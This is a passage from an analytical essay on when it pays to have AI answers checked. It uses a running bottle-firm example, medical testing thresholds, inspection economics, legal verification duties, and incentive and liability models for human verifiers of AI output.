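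A combined approach is to let the AI revise its answer a few times and then hand any case it hasn't resolved to an expert. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested this on questions about financial reports. An AI verifier scored each answer, and the system released the first one above a pass mark. Cho and Sun used experts' earlier judgements of a sample of answers to choose the pass mark and the number of attempts, aiming to keep errors below 5% of released answers. As that sample grew, the share of questions the system could answer without an expert rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, while about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

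At the bottle firm's stakes, an answer with a 1.2% chance of error is worth 94 units. If the firm released 24.2% of answers at that error rate and sent the rest to the lawyer, it would average 56.8 units per case, before the costs of the AI and the checks. The lawyer alone yields 45, so the firm could spend up to 11.8 units per case on those costs.

Cho and Sun also prove that lowering the pass mark or allowing more attempts can't reduce the number of answers released, but can raise or lower the error rate among them. The owner therefore can't tell from the number of answers that pass whether a looser rule is safe.

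### The same thresholds in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient at once, order a test first, or withhold treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

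| Medicine | Delegation to an AI |
|---|---|
| The patient has the disease | The AI's output is correct |
| Treat | Act on the output |
| Withhold treatment | Use the fallback |
| Share of sick patients who test positive | 1 − f |
| Share of healthy patients who test negative | d |
| Testing threshold | 0.799 |
| Test-treatment threshold | 0.971 |

Böttcher and Felder write the two medical thresholds as formulas. Replacing the benefit of treating a sick patient with G − F, and the harm of treating a healthy one with L + F, gives the formulas for the bottle firm. The one adjustment is that the lower threshold includes the cost of the AI, which the owner saves by going straight to the lawyer. Part of the idea is much older, as Charles Peirce used a similar calculation in 1884 to value tornado forecasts.

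An owner who has no lawyer and would otherwise do nothing is most like a doctor who withholds treatment. She should have the answer checked if the AI's accuracy is between 65.1% and 95.9%. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, report a much wider range for testing a stable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Without a test, doctors would treat such a patient above a 79.6% probability of tuberculosis, which is close to the owner's 80.2% threshold for acting on unchecked AI. With a rapid molecular test available, they should test if the probability is between 8.2% and 97%.

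The lower limits differ so much because tests of this kind give a false positive for only 2–4% of people without the disease, while the retired manager accepts 40% of wrong answers. If he accepted only 3% of them, checking would become worthwhile for an owner without a lawyer at an accuracy of 0.17.

Calculating these thresholds is safer than guessing them. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, most doctors said they wouldn't treat for tuberculosis below a probability of 20–50%, but the threshold calculated from the harms and benefits was around 2–3%. One possible reason is that doctors count a death caused by treatment as worse than one caused by failing to treat. An owner might likewise set her threshold too high if she would blame herself more for following bad AI advice than for missing a good opportunity.

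In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan criticises the standard thresholds because they treat a test's error rates as fixed. Many tests give a score, and the best cutoff for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this leads to too little testing.

The same applies to a verifier who can be more or less strict. On the research-level problems that Nie and colleagues used, voting caught 29.5% of wrong solutions when it could reject no correct ones, and 48.8% when it could reject up to 10% of the correct ones. At the bottle firm's stakes, and before the cost of checking, a verifier who rejects 10% of correct answers would add 39 units if the AI's accuracy is 0.80, while one who rejects none would add 26. If the AI's accuracy is 0.97, the first verifier would add 1.2 units and the second 3.9.

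## When checking lowers expected value

If the AI's accuracy is 0.99, the bottle firm gets 94 units on average from acting on its answers unchecked and 88.9 from having the retired manager check them. Most of the 5.05-unit difference is his £500 fee. But the firm would still lose 0.05 units if he worked for free, because he rejects some correct answers and the firm then pays the lawyer for advice it didn't need. This loss is small only because he rarely makes that mistake, and it can be large with a verifier who makes it more often.

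### When the check costs too much

A perfect verifier rejects every wrong answer and no correct ones. Each error he catches saves the firm L + F, or 445 units, so the check is worth its price only if

1 − a > c_V/(L + F) = 5/445 = 0.011.

If the AI is wrong less than 1.1% of the time, a £500 check isn't worth buying, however good the verifier.

Manufacturers face the same choice with incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) goes through examples of a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. The rule compares the share of bad parts with a ratio, which is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share is above this ratio, the manufacturer should inspect every part, and if it is below, none. Inspecting half of them is never the cheapest policy, because when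 all parts are equally likely to be bad, if inspecting one saves money on average, so does inspecting each of the others.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, and the tests cost the company nearly $18 per set. A department store, by contrast, was right to inspect every transaction. Each inspection cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500 on average, so inspection paid if more than 0.05% of transactions had mistakes. Its staff made mistakes in 0.1% of them.

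The rule requires a stable error rate and a realistic estimate of the harm. Papadakis describes factories that hoped to improve their processes enough to stop inspecting, but still couldn't after a long time. Baudin (2017) points out in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that the harm from letting a defect through is mostly damage to reputation, which is hard to quantify. Even a firm that stops inspecting has to test a few parts occasionally to check that the supplier's quality hasn't dropped. An AI tool also needs occasional testing because, as Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence*, its performance can change while its name and version stay the same.

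Deming also assumed that inspectors miss nothing. The retired manager misses 40% of errors, so his check raises expected value only if the AI's error rate is above 5/267, or 1.9%. Allowing for the correct answers he rejects raises this to 2.9%, which is equivalent to the earlier accuracy threshold of 0.971. Kovrr argues in *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026) that the usual break-even test for human review of AI overstates the value of review because it ignores the errors reviewers miss. Kovrr sells software for pricing AI risks, but the arithmetic is correct.

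Checks by another AI can be cheap. Anand, who builds AI systems for clients, describes a demonstration tool that compares a contract with a checklist of clauses for about 3 cents in 6 seconds. At that price, the bottle firm should buy a perfect check even for an AI that is wrong once in a million answers. Cost is therefore becoming a weak reason not to check, but a cheap verifier can still reject many correct answers.

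### When the verifier rejects too many correct answers

Suppose the check is free, and so is the fallback, which is right with probability r. If the verifier rejects a wrong answer, the fallback corrects it with probability r. If he rejects a correct one, the fallback spoils it with probability 1 − r. Checking therefore lowers accuracy if

(1 − a)dr < af(1 − r),

which rearranges to

d/f < [a/(1 − a)] / [r/(1 − r)].

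The left side is how many times more likely the verifier is to reject a wrong answer than a correct one. The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the fallback's odds.

If the AI tool is right 99% of the time (a = 0.99) and the fallback 95% of the time (r = 0.95), their odds of being right are 99 to 1 and 19 to 1. Checking then adds errors unless d/f is at least 99/19, or about 5.2. A verifier who catches 60% of wrong answers (d = 0.6) and rejects 15% of correct ones (f = 0.15) has a ratio of only 4. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The verifier catches 60 of these, and the fallback gets 57 of them right. But the verifier also rejects 1,485 correct answers, and the fallback gets about 74 of those wrong. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 117.

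The firm could easily fail to notice that the check introduced more mistakes than it corrected. Its records would show the 57 corrections, but the 74 new mistakes would look like the expert's fault.

If the fallback is more accurate than the AI, the right side is below 1, and even a verifier who rejected answers at random would raise accuracy. Checking risks lowering accuracy only when the AI is more accurate than whoever handles the rejected answers, which is no longer unusual. To break even, d/f would have to be at least 5.1 for the models and lawyers in the contract disputes described earlier, and at least 5.3 for the best model and the physicians in the primary-care comparison. At either ratio, a verifier who rejected 15% of correct answers would need to catch more than three quarters of the wrong ones.

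Some AI verifiers fall short of that. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from court briefs, added some false case summaries written by language models, and had AI agents look for the mistakes. An agent running GPT-5 found 84.4% of them, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the mistakes, but 76.1% of its flags were right.

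About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were wrong. If the same was true of the excerpts used for testing, and each flag concerned a different citation, the GPT-5 agent rejected about 40% of correct citations and Claude Code about 6%, which would give d/f values of 2.1 and 9.8. If each agent checked 10,000 answers containing 100 errors, with a 95% accurate fallback, the GPT-5 agent would leave about 218 errors and Claude Code about 72. The GPT-5 agent would more than double the number of errors, even though it catches more of them than Claude Code does. These conversions are rough, and newer models would probably do better, but the example shows why a high detection rate is a poor reason to trust a verifier.

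The retired manager's ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12, comfortably above 5.2. When the AI's accuracy is 0.99, he raises the firm's accuracy to 0.993, which is worth 1.61 units. However, the firm has to pay the lawyer 30 units for each of the 5.55% of answers he rejects, or 1.67 units on average. That is where the loss of 0.05 comes from: the extra accuracy costs slightly more than it is worth. With the lawyer's fee and the firm's own stakes included, a free check pays only if

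d/f > a(G − F) / [(1 − a)(L + F)] = 12.2,

and the manager just misses it.

### What a rejection is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a rejected answer is wrong:

(1 − a)d / [(1 − a)d + af] = 0.006/0.0555 = 0.108.

If the AI's accuracy is 0.99, nearly nine in ten of the answers the manager rejects are correct. Acting on a rejected answer is then worth about 46 units, compared with 45 for going to the lawyer. The owner should switch to the lawyer only if the probability that the answer is wrong exceeds 0.11. At an accuracy of 0.90, a rejected answer is wrong with probability 0.57, so she should clearly switch.

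A free check should not leave anyone worse off, because they could ignore the result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected utility of someone who uses it rationally. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds similar arguments in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's work of 1954.

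The proof is that without the information, a person has to choose one act for all circumstances, while with it she can choose the best act for each thing she might learn. She can still choose the original act every time if nothing else is better. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state, which will do at least as well as if it had to impose the same one on all of them.

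At an accuracy of 0.99, the bottle firm owner's best choice is to act on the answer whether the manager accepts or rejects it. She gets 94 units with or without a free check, so the check is worth nothing. As Torsell explains, information has positive value only if at least one possible result would change the choice. At an accuracy of 0.90, a rejection would change the owner's choice, and a free check is worth 24.2 units.

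The loss of 0.05 doesn't contradict Good, because checked AI means using the fallback after every rejection, and Good's decision maker can choose not to. A free check can do harm only if its verdict is binding or if somebody misreads it. On misreading, Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking.

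An owner can also misread an acceptance. If the AI's accuracy is 0.70, an answer the manager accepts is correct with probability 0.85. If the owner takes his acceptance as proof and acts on the answer, she gets about 24 units on average, whereas the lawyer would have given her 45.

Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" also excludes costs in time and lost opportunities, not just money. If the price of surplus bottles is falling, a check that takes a week isn't free, even if there is no charge for it. According to Wheeler, the standard view is that apparent exceptions to Good's result involve a hidden cost of learning. Here, that cost could be to the owner's reputation, because an owner who ignores the manager's written rejection and turns out to be wrong looks careless, whatever the odds were.

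Ahmed and Salow argue that there are real exceptions too. In one, the hand of an unmarked clock points in one of 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. If the true position is odd, the other two are even, and vice versa, so somebody who looks before betting on odd or even will bet wrong. The example works only because the person doesn't know exactly what she learned from looking. An owner who receives a verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" does know, so the exception doesn't apply.

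She should therefore treat a rejection as evidence, not as a veto. At an accuracy of 0.99, the odds that the AI's answer is right are 99 to 1 before the manager checks it. Dividing them by the manager's d/f of 12 gives the odds after a rejection, 8.25 to 1. The lawyer is the better choice only if the odds are below 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1 to 1.

Asking why he rejected the answer also helps. Suppose he can point to a contradicting clause for 50% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, and rejects another 10% of wrong answers and 4% of correct ones only because he has a bad feeling. His overall rejection rates are still 0.6 and 0.05. If he points to a clause, there is a 66% chance that the answer is right, so the owner should call the lawyer. If he only has a bad feeling, the chance is still 97.5%, and she should go ahead. If she makes that distinction, the check is worth 1.7 units before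 his fee instead of −0.05, but the fee is still higher than that.

Some of the citation checkers' flags were also better founded than others. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A missing record in an incomplete database is weak evidence that a case doesn't exist, much weaker than finding a different case at the cited volume and page.

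### The "verification-value paradox"

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) defines the net value of AI in legal practice as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification, and argues that it will often be negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in a commentary for the University of Auckland, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and reasons that as lawyers trust AI more, its mistakes harm clients more, so checking becomes more important and uses up the time saved.

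Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an example in which checking could use up most of the time an AI saves. The AI does ten hours' worth of legal research and returns 25 citations. A lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. At five minutes each, checking would take about two hours, and the AI would still save about eight.

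Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply published in November 2025, criticises the lack of such timings. It points out that lawyers already check the work of juniors and experts, and argues that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. Its other objections are that humans make mistakes too, that nobody should use a general chatbot for legal research, and that the studies of AI errors are out of date. A practising lawyer disagreed in the comments, arguing that looking for an invented case can take a long time because there is nothing to find, and that the lawyer also has to look for what the AI left out.

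The bottle firm's numbers show the most it should pay for the manager's check at different levels of AI accuracy.

| AI accuracy a | Highest cost at which checked AI beats unchecked AI | Highest cost at which checked AI beats the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 38 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 24 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 40 |
| 0.99 | below 0 | 49 |

At an accuracy of 0.90, using the AI with a check is better than hiring the lawyer as long as the check costs less than about 28 units, which is nearly the lawyer's full fee of 30. The manager charges 5 for the check, well below that limit.

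Some checks do take that much work. Williams distinguishes errors that are present in a document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a controlling case that the AI missed. A lawyer can look up a citation, but can find an omission only by redoing the research. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strong for work that has to be complete, but much weaker for work where the likely errors are visible on the page.

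In the table, a check adds less as the AI's accuracy rises, so the firm should be willing to pay less for it, while the advantage of checked AI over the lawyer grows. These results don't support the idea that better AI brings a matching rise in the cost of verification. A check could become more valuable, however, if people gave better AI more important work, as Yuvaraj expects. If G and L were ten times larger and fees stayed the same, the manager's check would be worth up to 271 units, instead of 24, to somebody who would otherwise use the AI unchecked.

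Whether checked AI would still beat the lawyer at those stakes depends on the AI's accuracy, a. At a = 0.90, the highest worthwhile cost of a check rises from 28 to 50 units. At a = 0.85, it falls from 17 to below zero, so the firm should hire the lawyer even if the check is free. The threshold is a = 0.889, where answers the manager has accepted are exactly as reliable as the lawyer's.

This makes the age of the evidence more important than the rest of the disagreement. Yuvaraj cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms gave false information 17–33% of the time. If that meant an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83, the manager's check would be worth at most 12 units compared with hiring the lawyer, and at 0.67 the firm shouldn't use the AI even with a free check. A verifier who caught every error would be worth up to 34 units at 0.67, but Yuvaraj thinks such exhaustive checking takes too long.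 More recent models achieved 88% on contract disputes, and at that accuracy the manager's check would be worth up to 24 units. Slaw's complaint about old studies is therefore serious, though a tool that reads contracts well may still cite cases that don't exist.

### When checking is a duty

A lawyer may have to check the AI's work even when checking lowers expected value. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 tells lawyers never to rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", according to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024). In June 2026, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) introduced a rule that lets lawyers use AI for court papers without disclosing it, but requires them to review the papers carefully and ensure they contain no fabricated material. According to Williams, the rule is a model that individual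 judges may adopt, and where they do, it also applies to people representing themselves.

Such a duty limits which options are allowed, so it should not be weighed in the expected utility formula. If a lawyer did include it, perhaps as the size of a fine times the chance of getting caught, breaking the rule would have the highest expected utility at some level of accuracy. The duty rules out unchecked AI at any accuracy. Ramirez (2025), in *The paradox of the value of verification*, likewise calls supervision non-negotiable. The formula can still help to choose among the remaining options, which Williams lists as declining the task, doing it without AI, using AI only for the parts that are easy to check, verifying everything, or verifying what one can and accepting responsibility for the rest.

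With the bottle firm's numbers and an accuracy of 0.99, such a duty costs 5.05 units per case. Checked AI is still worth nearly twice as much as the human expert, so the duty doesn't make the AI useless. The paradox would follow only if the required check cost about 49 units, well above the expert's whole fee.

How much checking the duty requires is still disputed. Opinion 512 says that a lawyer may need to verify less with a specialised legal tool, particularly one that has proved reliable in the lawyer's own experience. An article in the National Law Review calls that guidance wrong. Williams objects on more practical grounds that nobody has published the error rates a lawyer would need to justify checking less. A lawyer who has used a tool to summarise short documents, for instance, learns little from that about how well it will draft arguments from long ones. Without such figures, a lawyer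 has to verify everything or take a risk of unknown size, and Williams traces the paradox to this.

A duty can also make a rejection binding. A lawyer who can't establish that a case exists has to leave it out of the filing, even if the AI is usually right. But wrongly rejecting a real case does little harm here, because looking it up in a better database or citing another one is easy and usually works. The fallback is therefore worth almost as much as a correct answer.

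## Choosing how much to check, and who has reason to do it

So far, the retired manager has caught 60% of wrong answers for a fixed £500. But the owner can choose the detection rate by paying him to read the contract more or less carefully. Suppose each extra £100 of reading cuts his chance of missing an error by the same proportion, so that he misses 40% of errors after £500 of reading and 16% after £1,000. The owner should keep paying until another £100 of reading would prevent less than £100 of expected loss.

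If the AI's accuracy is 0.90, she should spend about £1,150 on checking. The manager then catches 88% of errors, and the verification gain is 25.1 units instead of 19.2. At 0.95, she should spend about £770. Just above 0.97, the best amount drops abruptly from about £470 to zero. If the manager wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers however briefly he reads, a very short check does as much harm as a long one and catches fewer errors.

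The owner has good reason to get this trade-off right because she pays for the check and bears the losses from errors. An employee who checks an AI's work puts in all the effort but bears only part of those losses.

### A worker who chooses her own effort

The model by Huang and colleagues describes such an employee. She delegates a task to the AI with probability x, instead of doing it by hand, and puts effort e, from 0 to 1, into checking the result. The detection rate is now a function of effort, d(e), which is zero without effort and rises by less with each extra bit of effort. If she catches an error, she redoes the task by hand.

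Her probability of success is

(1 − x)h + x[a + (1 − a)d(e)h],

where h is her own accuracy. Her expected cost is

(1 − x)c_H + x[c_A + c_V(e) + (1 − a)d(e)c_H],

where c_H is the cost of doing the task by hand and c_V(e) is the cost of checking. Because the model has no false rejections, extra checking can do harm only by costing more than it is worth.

Huang and colleagues prove that a worker's best choice is always manual work, pure delegation (unchecked AI) or verified delegation (checked AI). The choice depends on her execution efficiency, which is how little effort she needs to do the task by hand, and her verification reliability, which is how many errors she catches for a given effort. A worker who is efficient but unreliable at checking does the task by hand, and one who is neither efficient nor reliable delegates without checking. A worker who is reliable enough at checking delegates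 and checks the result.

Delegating only some of the time is never better for her than delegating everything or nothing. For any level of effort, her utility is a weighted average of what she gets from manual work (weight 1 − x) and from delegating (weight x). An average can't be higher than the larger of the two values, so x should be 0 or 1. So if a small change in her abilities makes delegating slightly better than manual work, she switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

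In their main illustration, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The stake is 14 for the worker and 26 for the institution that employs her, and the institution also bears 30% of her costs. Manual work costs her 5 × (1 − efficiency), the AI is free, and checking costs e. With r for verification reliability, the detection rate is

d(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2re).

A worker with an efficiency of 0.5 saves 2.5 by delegating. If she doesn't check, she gives up ten percentage points of accuracy, which are worth 1.4 to her, so she gains 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 from the lower accuracy and saves 0.75, so it is 1.85 worse off.

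Unchecked AI has higher expected utility than a human when its accuracy exceeds h − (c_H − c_A)/S. This threshold is 0.571 with the worker's stake and costs, and 0.721 with the institution's. The AI's accuracy is 0.65, so between these two options the worker is better off with the AI and the institution with the human.

Catching an error is worth 8 to her, because redoing the task adds 10.5 in expected success and takes 2.5 in effort. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 2.8 per task on average. The first bit of checking effort raises the detection rate by 2r per unit, where r is her reliability. She therefore gains from checking if 2.8 × 2r is greater than 1, or if r is above about 0.18. The table compares her best choice with manual work.

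| Verification reliability r | Effort e | Errors caught | Worker's gain | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 1.55 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% | 2.03 | 1.73 |

The institution breaks even at a reliability of about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker checks the AI's output, but the institution would be better off if she did the task by hand.

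If the worker in the last row also rejected 5% of correct outputs and redid those tasks, the institution's gain would fall from 1.73 to 1.50. When Huang and colleagues apply the model to radiologists, they exclude the 4.9% of cases in which a clinician seems to have overruled a correct AI reading.

The institution may also have a minimum standard, which in this example is a utility of 6.4 per task. The worker with an efficiency of 0.5 meets it by hand, with 6.75. With AI, she falls to 4.9 if she is too poor a verifier to check its work, but reaches about 8.5 if her verification reliability is 1. A slower worker, with an efficiency of 0.2, just misses the standard by hand, with 6.3, but reaches 8.1 with AI if her reliability is also 1. An employer choosing people to work with AI should therefore test how well they find its errors as well as how well they do the work themselves.

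### How a better AI or a better verifier can do harm

For example, a worker might have an efficiency of 0.8 and a verification reliability of just 0.1, and be able to do the task by hand at a cost of only 1. If the AI's accuracy is 0.65, she does the task by hand, and the institution gets 7.2. If the AI's accuracy rises to 0.70, delegating without checking saves her 1 and loses her only 0.7 in expected success, so she switches. The institution then gets 6.2, because the AI is right 70% of the time, while she was right 75% of the time.

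For this worker, unchecked delegation harms the institution only when the AI's accuracy is between 0.679 and 0.738. An institution should therefore be most careful when its AI is almost as accurate as its staff.

The institution can also end up worse off when the worker gets better at checking. Suppose the AI's accuracy is 0.65 and the same worker's reliability rises from 0.34 to 0.36. She then switches from doing the task by hand to delegating it, puts an effort of 0.76 into checking, and catches 35% of the errors. She gains only 0.02, and the institution loses 0.15. The institution gains only once her reliability is above about 0.39. Training that makes a poor verifier mediocre can therefore be worse for the institution than no training, if it also leads her to use the AI.

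So far, the worker has known how accurate the AI is. If she believed it was right 70% of the time when the true figure was 65%, the worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.1 would delegate without checking, and the institution would lose 2.3. If workers underestimate the AI, more of them work by hand, which prevents some delegation, both harmful and useful. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also studies how workers' misperceptions of AI affect their effort, and whether a more capable AI then improves the joint result.

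Huang and colleagues also vary other assumptions:

- If delegating has an extra cost that grows with the square of x, workers near the boundary delegate only part of their work, so the switch is less sudden.
- If workers have too little time to do the task by hand, poor verifiers delegate without checking even when they would rather not.
- If tasks vary in difficulty, the averages change more smoothly, because workers treat easy and hard tasks differently.
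- If redoing a task costs 20% less than doing it from scratch, the results hardly change.
- If the first few minutes of checking catch very little or cost a lot, workers also switch suddenly between not checking and checking thoroughly.

In all these versions, some workers still gain from delegating at the institution's expense. But Huang and colleagues say they chose the numbers to make such effects visible, so the illustration doesn't show how common they are. The model also covers only one worker and one task, with no learning or loss of skill.

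### Rewarding success or rewarding checking

The institution could give the worker a larger share of the benefit when a task succeeds. If it pays her 1 for each success, a worker with an efficiency of 0.71 and a reliability of 0.1 does the task by hand instead of delegating it without checking. The institution's utility rises from 4.9 to 6.3, even after subtracting the payment. A worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and the same reliability delegates without checking either way, so the institution pays 0.65 on average and gains nothing.

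Huang and colleagues also let the institution choose the best reward for each worker. But that version also assumes a benefit from motivation that grows with the square of the reward, and part of the improvement comes from this assumption.

If the institution can observe checking, it can pay for checking instead. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort improves its result by 0.31 for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.3, but by only 0.09 if her reliability is 1. For the more reliable worker, a flat payment made only for a complete check would be better. Raising her effort from 0.68 to 1 would leave her only 0.07 worse off and benefit the institution by 0.49, so a payment of slightly more than 0.07 would be enough.

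It is hard to tell whether she really checked. A log can show how long she had a document open, but not whether she read it. Huang and colleagues recommend rewarding "substantive" checking, which a log can't measure.

### Why attention costs more as errors become rarer

If an institution can't observe how much effort workers put into checking an AI's output, it has to pay them for results. The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, workers check less carefully when they realise that even a careful review is unlikely to find an error.

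Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, derive the result in a more general model. Suppose a verifier gets a bonus R whenever the final output is correct. With effort e, the output is correct with probability

1 − (1 − a)[1 − d(e)].

A little more effort raises this probability by (1 − a)d′(e) per unit, where d′(e) is the rate at which the detection rate rises with effort. It also costs him c′(e) per unit. He therefore chooses the effort at which

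R(1 − a)d′(e) = c′(e), so R = c′(e) / [(1 − a)d′(e)].

If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the owner has to offer a bonus ten times as large to get the same effort from the person checking its output. She also has to pay the bonus in nearly every case, because the output is nearly always correct whether he checks it or not.

Suppose the retired manager can either read the contract properly, which takes 5 units of effort, or accept the answer without checking it. For simplicity, assume he never rejects a correct answer and the lawyer corrects every error the manager catches. Reading the contract is then worth his effort only if the bonus is at least 5/[0.6(1 − a)].

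| AI accuracy a | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Bonus per correct decision | Average pay per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 120 | 42 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 83 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 167 | 163 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 833 | 830 |

At an accuracy of 0.90, a check costs the owner £8,000, compared with £500 if she could watch the checker read. In the running example, the check is worth at most 26 units before his fee, at an accuracy of 0.892, while the bonus would cost about 74. The owner should therefore never offer the bonus, and should choose between the lawyer and unchecked AI instead.

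The result depends on the verifier caring only about money. If the manager is conscientious, £500 is enough. The result also depends on Yin and colleagues' assumption that pay can't be negative. If it could, the owner could charge the manager a large fee in advance for the chance to earn the bonus.

A more complex bonus scheme doesn't solve the problem if it still depends only on how many final outputs are correct. Yin and colleagues prove that the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, even with random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy, or comparisons between workers. For a risk-neutral verifier, their lower bound on pay under these schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. This bound doubles when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.99%, whereas a fixed bonus per correct output would have to be a hundred times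 larger.

Their solution is to plant errors. With probability ρ, the employer replaces the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong, and pays a bonus b if the verifier corrects it. A risk-neutral verifier then chooses the effort at which

ρbd′(e) = c′(e).

If the owner plants an error in one answer out of ten and pays the manager 83 units for each one he finds, the manager's average pay no longer depends on the AI's accuracy. With a 0.6 chance of finding a planted error, he earns 0.1 × 0.6 × 83, or about 5 units, on average.

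The employer can create such errors by altering the AI's answers or by reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. The planted errors have to look natural, because a verifier who can recognise them has no reason to read the rest carefully. The method suits a company that reviews thousands of similar outputs. A firm with a few contracts a year could mix in some old contracts, but it would have to pay for those checks as well.

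The owner could instead pay the manager a bounty for each AI error he finds, once the lawyer confirms it. Yin and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because the pay depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final decision was right. The bounty would have to rise as errors became rarer, but the manager would collect it less often, so his average pay could stay near 5 units. He would also have to lose money for wrong rejections, or he could collect every bounty by rejecting every answer unread. At an accuracy of 0.99, the bounty would be over £83,000, but he would have only 6 chances in 1,000 of earning it, and few people would accept those terms.

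In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) find a similar effect in investment projects where people and AI do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay her more to stop her from shirking. AI can therefore raise both pay and demand for workers.

Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a company might respond to the contracting paradox: adopt AI more slowly, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It recommends using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. For example, suppose 100 answers contain 10 errors, and 9 of those errors are in 20 answers of a recognisable kind. If a verifier reads only those 20, nearly half of them contain an error, so his reading is much more likely to earn him a bonus.

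### Who should pay when an error causes harm

A user who has to pay for harm caused by an AI tool's errors needs no bonus to check its output carefully. But making the user pay may leave the AI company with less reason to improve the tool. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) compare these two effects in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*.

In one model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a client. An AI advises which to choose, and the expert can check whether its advice rests on false information. In one example, the risky option is worth 4 to the expert but harms the client 30% of the time. When it does, the harm is 20, and the expert also loses 4 in reputation. Checking lowers the expert's payoff by 0.2, catches 80% of hallucinations and never rejects reliable output.

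If the expert is liable, the formulas give three ranges of accuracy, as they did for the bottle firm. He takes the safe option if the AI's accuracy is below 0.57, checks favourable advice between 0.57 and 0.95, and follows it unchecked above that. These choices are also efficient for society, because he bears the whole loss from a mistake. If the AI company is liable, he follows favourable advice unchecked whatever the AI's accuracy, since he risks only his reputation.

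But if the expert is liable, the company doesn't invest in accuracy, because customers can't see the investment and so won't pay more for it, and the company doesn't pay for the harm. In this example, making the expert liable gives the better overall result when the AI's accuracy before any investment is between 0.57 and about 0.83. Above that, making the company liable is better, even though the expert stops checking.

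De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the expert liable unless he checked. This gives him a strong reason to check, but sometimes he would do so only to pass the blame to the AI company. For low-risk activities, he is more likely to make such wasteful checks when they are poor, because a poor check is less likely to find a problem that would leave him liable. Courts would also need proof that he checked, and sometimes of what he found.

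A better solution is to make the AI's accuracy public. Customers would then pay more for a more accurate product, and making the expert liable would give both sides the right incentives. The lack of published error rates is therefore a problem for liability too.

Like a liable expert, the bottle firm bears its own losses, so its owner has good reason to have the answer checked. In this model, though, the AI company has no reason to make its answers more accurate.

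In a competitive market, a company may still check its answers to keep its customers. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from AI models, check them and resell them. A customer who receives a false answer never comes back. The seller therefore checks only if

cost of checking ≤ δ × (reduction in the error rate) × (future profit from the customer),

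where δ is the weight the seller gives to the next period. Without repeat business, δ is zero and nobody checks. Competition can't push the price down to cost either, because a seller who makes no profit from a customer has no reason to keep one.

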